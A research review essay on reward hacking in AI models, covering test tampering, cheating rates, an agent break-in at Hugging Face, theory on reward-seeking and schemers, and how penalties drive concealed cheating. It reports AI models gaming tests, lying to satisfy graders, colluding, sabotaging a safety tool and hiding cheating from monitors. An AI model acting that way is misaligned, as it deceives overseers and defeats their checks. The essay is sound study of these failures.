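Over the run, the pass rate on the training tests rose to 86 percent. On the complete tests, it peaked at 49 percent around step 100 and then fell to 12 percent. By the end, nearly 65 percent of the programs passed the training tests but failed almost all of the complete ones. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going well.

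Commercial coding agents also hack rewards. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where the agents could easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. Editing the test files is a form of reward tampering, which means changing the process that computes the reward. *EvilGenie* reports explicit reward hacking by both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

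### How a hack takes hold

Beigi and colleagues also looked for warning signs before cheating became common. At different stages of training, they showed the model a finished program and asked whether it was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and what loophole, if any, it could exploit. Two other language models scored the replies. The model first got better at judging correctness, then at predicting whether a program would pass the tests, and then at explaining how to exploit them. All three abilities improved before cheating became frequent. Versions of the model that rarely cheated but did well on these questions tended to cheat a lot later.

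These abilities seem to help cause the cheating. When Beigi and colleagues removed the internal activity patterns associated with them, the model cheated less but kept most of its coding ability. When they closed some loopholes, the model switched to others that still earned reward. Rewarding only real solutions reduced cheating, but the model could still explain how to fool the tests, and it soon resumed cheating when they restored the flawed reward.

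A high score on these questions shows only that a model could cheat, because an honest programmer also benefits from knowing what a test will accept. Beigi and colleagues found that models with higher scores also behaved worse on tests unrelated to coding. This is weaker evidence, because they compared successive stages of training, and anything else that increased during training would show the same correlation.

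Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes cheating worse or only preserves the model's existing behaviour. The multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, in which a faulty grader accepted certain wrong answers, suggests that both can happen. In theory, an ideal training process that also penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour makes rewarded answers more likely but keeps their relative proportions the same. If 13 in 100 rewarded answers to a question were wrong before training, the same share would be wrong afterwards.

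Real training differs from this because the model uses the same weights to answer every question. Suppose it gives one particular wrong answer equally often on every question, and the grader accepts that answer on 60 percent of them, for an average reward of 0.6. If the average reward across all the model's answers is 0.4, the wrong answer is better than average and training tends to make it more common. Once the model has improved and its average reward is 0.8, the same wrong answer is worse than average and training tends to suppress it. This simple rule assumes that every question influences the others equally, which wasn't true of the model in the experiment.

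Li and colleagues attribute 43 percent of the variation in cheating across their experiments to how many questions accepted the same wrong answer, and only 12 percent to how many wrong answers the grader accepted per question. When they gave each question its own separate parameters, sharing a wrong answer between questions no longer affected cheating. The network was tiny, so the percentages are weak evidence about large models, but the experiment shows that a grader's overall error rate is a poor predictor of how much cheating the grader will cause.

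More training on the same reward won't necessarily correct behaviour that the designer doesn't want. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple grid-based games from 2017, so that language models could play them as text. In some of the games, the reward the agent receives differs from a hidden score for what the designer wants. When they trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward, that reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before trying safer ones. Prompts that encouraged exploration didn't solve the problem, and neither did assigning credit to individual steps more precisely.

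### How often current models cheat

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks. In each task, the model has to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, by breaking into a simulated system within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as breaking these rules or going outside the scope of the task to reach the goal by a shortcut. Common examples include searching the internet for the solution and attacking a computer that isn't the target. AISI did not prompt any of the models to cheat.

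According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute (AISI) found that all five models it analysed tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because another language model searched the records for cheating and may have missed some cases. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often than weaker ones, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter a great deal.

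In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published much more varied figures from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks and covers 20 models. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
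|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The July figure of 14.1 percent is for GPT-5.4 and the December figure of 0.8 percent is for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the two models faced different tasks, so the figures don't show that cheating by OpenAI's models fell. AISI asked its models to break into systems, where they could easily break the rules by attacking the wrong computer, while Gray Swan gave its models ordinary work. The definitions also differ. In one of Gray Swan's examples, an agent that was freeing up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan counts this as reward hacking because the agent crossed a boundary, even though it did not fool a grader. Only a test of the same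 models on the same tasks could show whether cheating has become rarer.

The two bodies also calculate their rates differently. The 14.1 percent is a share of all runs, whereas Gray Swan averages the rates for 25 scenarios. Under Gray Swan's method, a model that always cheats in two scenarios and never in the others would score 8 percent, the same as a model that cheats 8 percent of the time in every scenario. A developer might be able to fix the first model by closing two loopholes, but the second would need a broader remedy. Small differences between models mean little because the scores are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

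A low rate of reward hacking on one set of tasks also doesn't mean the rate will be low on harder tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four developers on multi-step tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Some models almost never cheated on the standard tasks but cheated more on harder versions. The paper suggests that the developers' safety training limits cheating only when the model is able to find an honest solution.

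Cheating can also make models look much more capable than they are. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. The models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating, so more than a third of all passes came from cheating.

NIST, the American standards agency, had earlier found successful cheating in only 0.3 percent of its records from Cybench, a similar set of tasks. The gap may come partly from differences in models and internet access, and partly from detection, since NIST used records that researchers had collected for other purposes and warned that its search could have missed cases. Published cheating rates depend so much on the method that a single figure for how often AI cheats would be meaningless.

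### Misread instructions, honest errors and exploitation

A model that searches the internet for an answer may have misread its instructions as allowing this. A model can also make an honest error, trying to do the task and wrongly believing it has succeeded. A model deliberately exploits the grader when it recognises that the grader will accept something the user doesn't want, and submits it anyway. All three can earn the same reward. In the sorting example, the model described its fake answer as correct at step 40 and as wrong at step 140, and earned full marks both times.

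The gridworld games show how easily observers can confuse these cases. Çağatan and Zhao told the models which actions they could take, but not the purpose of the games or how scoring worked. One game is a small boat race, unrelated to OpenAI's, in which the agent should follow arrows around a circuit. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two squares, collecting the reward on one of them. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploit, but GPT-5-mini seems to have been confused. It averaged only 9.4 points of visible reward, while a Qwen model that completed laps averaged 24.1. An agent that was successfully gaming the reward should have earned more than one that did the job properly.

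Unclear instructions explained part of the failure. Another version of Qwen, which did not write out its reasoning at length, raised its hidden score in the boat race from −9 to 22 when the prompt told it to complete laps, though the version that reasoned at length scored 48 without being told.

Good results can also be accidental. In a game that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, the Qwen model that reasoned at length got a very high hidden score because it didn't resist. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off-switch square for an item to collect. When it walked onto the square and the game shut it down, it concluded that it had collected the item.

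If models cheat because they don't know the rules, stating the rules should stop them. Kouremetis tested this by telling models to solve the tasks legitimately and not to search for solutions. A stricter prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Unclear rules may therefore have caused some of the original cheating, but the threat of failure could also have deterred models that already understood the rules. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, which ignorance of the rules can hardly explain. In four models, the prompt increased cheating.

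Impossible tasks provide clearer evidence of exploitation. If an honest attempt at an ordinary task succeeds 90 percent of the time and an attempt to cheat succeeds 20 percent of the time, honesty earns the higher score. When the task is impossible, an honest attempt always fails, so even an unreliable trick scores higher on average. *When agents prefer hacking to failure*, a post on LessWrong, tested four models in 24 scenarios and found that agents with impossible tasks often tampered with the evaluation even when the prompt forbade it, and often acknowledged that they were being dishonest to avoid failing. GPT-5-mini cheated consistently once the task became impossible, while Llama 4 Maverick rarely did.

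AISI saw the same pattern when a setup error made a task unsolvable. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt did no damage but set off a security alert.

Researchers can also test for exploitation by changing what a model believes about the grader. A model that had only misread the task, or was following a crude habit, should behave the same way whoever is checking. *Why do models task game* finds that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task instead depended on its beliefs about oversight, how capable the grader was, and whether partial success earned points. This is good evidence of strategic behaviour in that model, though a model can take account of a grader without caring about reward for its own sake.

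Asking the model whether it cheated is less reliable. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Some may have thought the cheating was allowed. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it, although in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. In Thaman's tests, models gave an explicit rationale in 72 percent of the cheating episodes, but many of these rationales presented the shortcut as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Such a rationale could be a sincere mistake or an excuse, and readers can't tell which from the text alone.

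### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test, ExploitGym, asked each agent to capture a flag by exploiting a particular flaw in a piece of software. Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw couldn't be exploited, which the test's makers had not realised. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

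The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They held back because they expected the grader to read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained improperly. So they tried to learn how the grader worked and how to deceive it, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that their main motive seemed to be understanding the grader, not stealing the answers.

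As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents expected, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Their behaviour depended on the incentive they believed they faced, so a principal who wants to predict what such agents will do has to know both what the grader checks and what the agents expect it to check. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others, which an agent concerned only with its own score would have little reason to do.

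Agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks, so misread instructions can't explain it. But the incident is weak evidence of how often agents behave this way. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and one of the models involved was an unusually persistent internal model. METR had about 1,300 records of individual runs to examine, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. About 7 percent of the records it evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents themselves.

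### How far the evidence reaches

In October 2026, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues published *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review of 19 studies of properties that might lead to developers losing control of AI systems. They assessed whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and produced findings that would hold outside the experiment. Only two of the studies concerned reward hacking. Both found it, including cases where models went from simple gaming to reward tampering, and standard countermeasures did not eliminate it. But the rates were low, and neither study had confirmed that the behaviour arises under natural conditions.

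Uuk and colleagues therefore rate the evidence on reward hacking as "weakly plausible", the same label they give to the evidence for loss of control as a whole. The label describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of harm, and applies only to systems available up to mid-2025. Since then, AISI and Kouremetis have found cheating in models that nobody had prompted to cheat, and the Hugging Face attack reached a real company. These findings leave little doubt that current models hack their rewards, but they are much weaker evidence that this will lead to loss of control. They also still come from tests, where agents may behave differently than in real use.

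Evidence from everyday use is weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents and uses a language model to sort them. The model labels 217 of the 3,607 reports (6.0 percent) as reward hacking and 1,566 (43.4 percent) as overeagerness. Nobody has verified the reports. They also can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because people seldom post when an agent does what they asked, and may never notice that a program passes its tests but doesn't work.

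## Whether trained systems come to pursue the reward itself

A coding agent that edits its test files may be choosing whatever it expects the grader to reward, or it may just have picked up a habit of editing test files. Both earn the same score in training, but they lead to different behaviour later, when the agent works without a grader or comes across a way of raising its score that nobody thought to block.

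### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that training a system with reward does not, in general, make it pursue reward itself. He used the term "reward optimiser" for a system that would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. He thought many people assumed that capable systems would be reward optimisers almost by definition.

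One of his examples is a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the robot's network is using as it works, which are about rubbish and bins. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button. If it has come to care about clearing rubbish, it may even have a reason not to press the button, since it can predict that doing so repeatedly would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish on the floor.

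Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that aim at reward, because it also selects for systems that aim at anything that always accompanies reward. If a game rewards an agent only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then agents that aim for reward, for the goal or for red things all do equally well. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people don't generally try to have as many as they can.

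Some theorems guarantee that a learning method will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but only if it explores far more than any real system does. Turner compares this limited exploration to a person avoiding drug addiction by never trying drugs. He later added a note limiting his argument to policy gradient methods, which do not themselves plan ahead.

### The replies

In the comments under *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a system with a good understanding of the world will usually score higher by choosing whatever it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task, so he expected gradient descent to favour the first approach over time. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought this depended on how often the two approaches lead to different behaviour. If people rate a chatbot's answers, a system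 that tries to give the answer the rater will like nearly always earns slightly more reward than one with any other aim. If the approaches differ only when a system can seize control of its own reward, training may never include a case where aiming at reward earns more.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen makes a different objection, that a policy can plan for reward even when the method that trained it doesn't. Suppose only the left of two levers pays out, and the policy gradient trains a simple network with no memory to pull it. If the experimenter then swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling the left one, much as Turner would expect. But if the network also receives its recent rewards as input, and the experimenter keeps swapping the levers during training, the trained network responds to a new swap by pulling the wrong lever a few times and then switching, even though its weights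 stay fixed.

An invented example shows why that policy is sensible. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the bad one 20 percent, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the levers have just been swapped. An unrewarded pull on the previously good lever is four times as likely after a swap as without one. Five in a row multiply the odds of a swap by 4⁵ = 1,024, raising them to just above even. A statistician trying to maximise reward would change levers at the same point.

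So the training method alone can't support Turner's conclusion. The example is weaker evidence of what the network is pursuing, because the payout is the only thing in the game to pursue. Language models are more like the second network than the first, because they can use earlier results in a conversation without any change to their weights.

Turner has since given up one of his reasons, the assumption that a system would know nothing about reward early in training and so would form other aims first. Language models have already read about reward, graders and AI systems that chase high scores, and training may strengthen any such thoughts a model already has. A model may also have absorbed the stereotype that clever AI systems want reward, and act accordingly. Turner now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, but he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce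 it.

Turner doesn't accept that the recent spate of cheating proves him wrong. In his view, a model that hard-codes the expected answers has found an unintended solution to its task, whereas a reward optimiser would care about the reward signal for its own sake and might overwrite the code that computes it. The term "reward hacking" covers both. Turner acknowledges that his defence is weakened because a reward optimiser need not tamper with anything, and nobody has a reliable way of testing why a system chose an ordinary-looking action. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may only mean that it wants to do well.

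Turner has said what would change his mind. He predicts that nobody will credibly show standard reinforcement learning producing a system that, across varied tasks, prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward more than 70 percent of the time. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, without having been told to maximise reward or trained on examples of doing so. He also predicts that nobody will show this arising from reinforcement learning alone, for instance in a model that has never read about AI.

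### Several motives, one score

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, try to work out which motives training would favour. They say a system has a motive for X if it tends to choose actions it believes will lead to X. This definition is for predicting behaviour and implies nothing about how the network is built. Training strengthens a motive if the motive leads to actions that cause training to strengthen it.

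One example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Its actions affect both, and therefore its reward. The reward determines which motives still influence the agent after its release, and those motives have further effects in the world.

Agents that aim at different points along this chain can behave identically in training. One might aim at the reward itself. Another, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a schemer, might have a long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and earn reward only because it expects to need influence after release. A third might have no general aim, only a set of habits, such as passing tests and scoring well with the reward model, that together happen to earn the maximum reward.

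The motive the developers intended may do worse than any of these. If one test in ten contains a mistake, an agent that cares only about writing correct code will fail that test, while agents with the other three motives will pass it.

Mallen and Shlegeris compare the result to Bayesian updating, in which the final probability of a hypothesis depends on both its starting probability and the evidence. In the table, which uses invented numbers, training multiplies the odds of each of the three unintended motives by 20 relative to the intended one.

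| Motive | Probability before training | Probability after training | Response to an honest offer of high reward for doing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developers intended | 90% | 31% | Refuses |
| Patchwork of habits | 8% | 55% | Depends on the habits |
| Reward | 1.5% | 10% | Accepts |
| Long-term goal (schemer) | 0.5% | 3% | Probably refuses, to keep its influence |

The patchwork ends up ahead of the other two here only because it started ahead. All three receive the same reward, so the reward doesn't change their relative proportions.

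The outcome therefore depends heavily on the starting probabilities, which nobody knows. The text a model has read makes familiar behaviour more likely. A single aim that works everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of habits, and it copes better with unfamiliar tasks. Schemers can have any of a huge number of long-term goals, so scheming is more likely if one simply counts the possible goals. However, a reward-seeker doesn't have to work out why reward would help with some distant goal, and a goal that never affects behaviour in training might gradually disappear. Developers also describe the behaviour they want at length, which may make the intended motive more likely from the start. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their model could fail altogether if motives depend heavily on the order in which a system learns things.

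The last column of the table suggests an experiment, which Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls an honest test. Developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training inside a sealed environment, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A pure reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then refuse to release it. But the model may not believe the offer. If developers respond to bad results by training the model to avoid them, they may only teach it to distrust such offers, or favour a system that will give up reward now to remain in use.

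### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reading a model's written reasoning seems simpler. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI tracked how often its reasoning model o3 mentioned grading or oversight that wasn't part of the scenario it was given. The rate rose during capabilities training, before any safety training, even on tasks where the reasoning didn't get longer. The model also began to use words like "scoreboard" and "watchers" for whatever might be judging it.

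A fall in this kind of reasoning is hard to interpret. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify logs, the reasoning appeared in 54.9 percent of runs at the end of the capabilities training and 2.7 percent in the released model, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its bad reasons.

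In July 2026 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). To measure reward-seeking without relying on what a model writes, the researchers change the model's beliefs about what its grader rewards and see how far its behaviour follows.

The researchers trained each model further on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, training manuals and meeting transcripts, that present a false claim as fact. One example is the claim that OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher marks to code with single quotation marks. They didn't state the grader's preferences in the prompt because capable models tend to recognise this as a test. The documents never show an AI system acting on the claim, since the model might then simply copy that behaviour.

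One belief is not enough. A model that has learned that the grader likes single quotes may conclude that users like them too, and use them to please the users. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against another authority with the opposite preference. This was either users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control that should matter little to a coding model, a fictional European law. They trained two copies of the same model, with the preferences reversed in the second copy. If R is the share of answers that have some feature f, G is the grader and D is the other authority, then

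grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers the opposite) − R(G prefers the opposite, D prefers f)

Suppose f is the use of single quotes. If the first copy uses them in 90 percent of answers and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the other authority over the grader would have a negative gap.

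Højmark and colleagues converted each rate p to log(p/(1 − p)) before subtracting, so that they could average across different features and tasks. On this scale, a rise from 50 to 60 percent counts as 0.41 and a rise from 98 to 99 percent counts as 0.70, so a small change still counts when a behaviour is already almost universal.

They applied the method to four versions of o3 saved at different points in its capabilities training. They trained 36 copies of each version, covering three matters of coding style and every pair of authorities in both directions, and ran the copies on 14 coding tests. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late versions, whichever authority it was compared with. Gaps between the other authorities changed little, though they should have grown too if later versions were just better at absorbing documents. The growth in the grader's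 favour was clear on short Python exercises but uncertain on some more realistic programming tasks.

### When the grader prefers a lie

The choice of quotation marks is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty as the disputed preference. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but the task turns out to require it. The table shows the share of about 300 runs in which the model broke its promise.

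| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its word 91 percent of the time when it believed the grader valued honesty, even though, in the same documents, its developers wanted the task finished. Anyone who tested only that copy would have thought it reliably honest. The same pattern appeared in a second scenario, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

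Højmark and colleagues checked this measurement on three models with known leanings, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method mostly identified the right authority, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. They also applied the method to two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to pass by rewriting the tests. On one style choice in the short Python exercises, the average grader gap was 33 points for the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. None of the invented documents mentioned rewriting tests, so the cheating models had apparently learned to lean more towards graders in general.

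This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader can affect what a model does, including whether it lies, and that reinforcement learning can increase the effect. It doesn't show why the model follows the grader. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up to the experiment, accepts that the results fit both a model that pursues approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect some other goal. The first seems more likely for current models. The follow-up suggests distinguishing between the two by changing what a model believes about the grader's power over its goals.

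The late version of o3 doesn't meet Turner's conditions either. In the promise test, lying was a way of completing the task, so the model never had to give up the task for reward. In the style tests, it followed the grader on a point that didn't affect the task. It didn't try to alter the reward signal in any of these tests.

A commenter on the forum version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* objects that these versions of o3 had no safety training, which might have made them give more weight to OpenAI's wishes. The commenter also finds a company leadership with a strict policy on quotation marks a strange authority to set in conflict with a grader. These are fair points about how far the results apply to released models, but the commenter also notes that gpt-oss-120b, a released model with safety training, favoured the grader before anyone taught it to cheat.

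Some of the gap may also reflect which documents the model recalled. In one published transcript, it recalled what the grader wanted but not what the leadership wanted. Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations of this kind, and none accounted well for the growth over training. However, they had only one training run to study. One of them also told another reader that he or she expected invented documents might stop fooling more capable models.

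### What learning to cheat does to other behaviour

The larger grader gap in the cheating models is one sign that reward hacking can change more than the rewarded behaviour. In an early test for a more drastic change, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Anthropic's Claude on tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, starting with flattery, and then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model rewrote this code in far fewer than 1 percent of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts the result in his favour, since the model nearly always left an obviously broken reward alone. But the model did sometimes rewrite the code, which nobody had trained it to do.

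Anthropic found much broader effects in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the company's researchers gave a pretrained model hints about ways to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in ordinary chat, but it still misbehaved in programming tasks.

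Because of the hints, this is a test of what can follow once a model learns to cheat, and is a poor guide to how often that happens. OpenAI ran some of the same tests on o3 during its capabilities training and found no misaligned behaviour. But successful reward hacking was very rare in that part of o3's training, so the model had little cheating to generalise from.

Because blocking every shortcut is difficult, Anthropic tried permitting reward hacking in the instructions a model sees during training, a method called inoculation prompting. The model can still cheat and earn reward for it, but The Decoder reports that the wider misbehaviour fell sharply with prompts that encouraged hacking and was far worse with prompts that strictly forbade it.

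The likely explanation is that the instructions determine whether taking a shortcut counts as disobedience. If they forbid the shortcut and the model takes it anyway, the reward reinforces disobedience as well as the shortcut, and a model trained on a great deal of writing about people may connect disobedience with lying and sabotage. If the instructions allow the shortcut, the model can take it without disobeying. In Mallen and Shlegeris's terms, following instructions then no longer reduces the model's reward, so the motive to follow them is more likely to survive training.

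This is consistent with Kouremetis's finding that strict warnings reduced cheating in cybersecurity tests. Those models had finished training, so no reward reinforced any cheating that continued despite the warnings. A developer could reasonably permit cheating during training and forbid it once the model is in use.

Anthropic already uses inoculation prompting when training Claude, as a backstop for hacks it fails to notice. But Højmark and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showing that the misbehaviour can survive inoculation and reappear in particular contexts. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* predicts that inoculation would slow the growth of reward-seeking without stopping it, and could speed it up where the model hadn't noticed any conflict between the reward and what its developers wanted. Nobody has yet tested these predictions.

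## How agents and those who reward them adapt to each other

In inoculation prompting, a developer changes the rules of training after seeing how a model responded to the old ones. Principals routinely make such changes, adding penalties, raising targets and retraining models, and agents then adapt. An incentive's eventual effect can therefore be very different from its initial effect.

### When a penalty deters

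The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people decide whether to break a rule by comparing what they would gain with what they expect to lose. If g is the gain, F the penalty and p the probability of getting caught, the penalty deters someone who is indifferent to risk when

p × F > g

If a violation brings a gain of 1 and the penalty is 4, the chance of detection has to exceed 25 percent for the violation to be a loss on average. At 20 percent, the expected penalty is 0.8 and the violation still gains 0.2 on average, while at 30 percent the expected penalty is 1.2 and it loses 0.2.

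Only the product of the penalty and the chance of detection matters in Becker's condition, so a penalty of 100 would work with barely more than a 1 percent chance of detection. This gives a principal a reason to threaten large penalties rather than pay for more inspections. But people don't seem to treat the two as interchangeable. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which applies criminology to reward hacking, cites research showing that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the sanction. Becker's condition also assumes that the penalty doesn't change how people see the act, as the Haifa day-care fine may have done by turning lateness into something parents could buy.

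### An inspector with incentives

Becker's condition takes the chance of detection as given, but that chance depends on an inspector, who also decides whether inspecting is worthwhile. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it to model AI training.

Suppose an inspector spends 1 on each inspection and gains 5 from each violator caught. If everyone obeys the rule, inspecting wastes money, so the inspector stops. Everyone then breaks the rule, which makes inspecting worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, agents break the rule some of the time and the inspector inspects some of the time.

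Each side mixes its behaviour like this only if both of its options leave it equally well off on average. For the agent, this requires p × 4 = 1, so the inspector must inspect 25 percent of the time. For the inspector, it requires q × 5 = 1, where q is the share of agents who violate, so 20 percent of agents must violate.

| Penalty for a violation | Value of a catch to the inspector | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
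|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 25% | 20% |
| 8 | 5 | 12.5% | 20% |
| 4 | 10 | 25% | 10% |

Doubling the penalty halves the inspection rate and leaves the violation rate unchanged. The harsher penalty reduces violations at first, but inspections then catch fewer people, so the inspector checks less often until violating is as worthwhile as before. The principal still saves money on enforcement. Making a catch more valuable to the inspector, as in the last row, does reduce violations.

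This result depends on a catch being worth the same to the inspector when the penalty rises. If the inspector kept the fines, then with an inspection cost of 1, raising the penalty from 4 to 8 would cut violations from 25 to 12.5 percent. The result also disappears if the inspector can commit to a fixed rate. Anyone who knew that the inspector would always check 26 percent of cases would obey. But that promise is hard to keep once everyone is obeying and every inspection looks pointless.

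Real agents and inspectors may never reach the equilibrium either. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it is not generally a stable attractor, so two sides that adjust gradually may keep cycling, with violations rising when inspections are rare and falling when they are frequent.

### Tax audits in Denmark

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, tested how detection affects cheating in a field experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authorities thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year, the authorities sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

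Kleven and colleagues found that an earlier audit substantially increased the income people reported themselves, which suggests that being audited had raised their estimate of the chance of getting caught. The letters also increased it, and had a larger effect when they stated a higher probability of an audit. Because audits and letters were assigned at random, differences in honesty between the groups can't explain these results.

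*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* also found that people evaded tax on 0.3 percent of the income that employers, banks and other third parties reported directly to the authorities, but on 37 percent of the income that only the taxpayer reported. Since third parties report 95 percent of all income, these rates imply that people evade tax on roughly 2 percent of income overall. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary from the American economic research organisation NBER, says the study attributes low evasion in advanced economies more to the difficulty of cheating than to moral reluctance. The comparison between kinds of income is less secure than the one based on letters, because nobody assigned people to kinds of income at random. People who are more willing to cheat may choose work that lets them do so.

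The experiment therefore supports the part of Becker's condition that concerns detection. It can't test the surprising result of the inspection game, because the researchers changed the chance of an audit but not the penalty. The audits were also random, whereas the inspector in the game responds to how much cheating to expect.

### Penalties in AI training

In AI training, a penalty is a reduction in reward, and the inspector is usually a program or another model that monitors the work. Becker's condition helps predict which behaviour training will strengthen, even if the model being trained does not reason about getting caught. Suppose cheating earns an extra reward of 1 and detection reduces reward by 4. Cheating that the monitor detects 90 percent of the time lowers reward by 2.6 on average, so training suppresses it. Cheating that the monitor detects only 10 percent of the time still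 raises reward by 0.6 on average, so training can strengthen it.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models how an agent adapts when its developer penalises cheating. In its example, the monitor used in training detects 90 percent of overt cheating and 10 percent of concealed cheating. After the developer adds the penalty, the agent settles on honest work for tasks it can solve and concealed cheating for those it can't. The share of episodes that the monitor flags falls from 29 to 3 percent. A separate monitor, which detects 60 percent of concealed cheating, flags 30 percent of episodes before the penalty and 18 percent at the end. If neither monitor raises false alarms, these figures imply that cheating fell only from about 34 to 30 percent of episodes.

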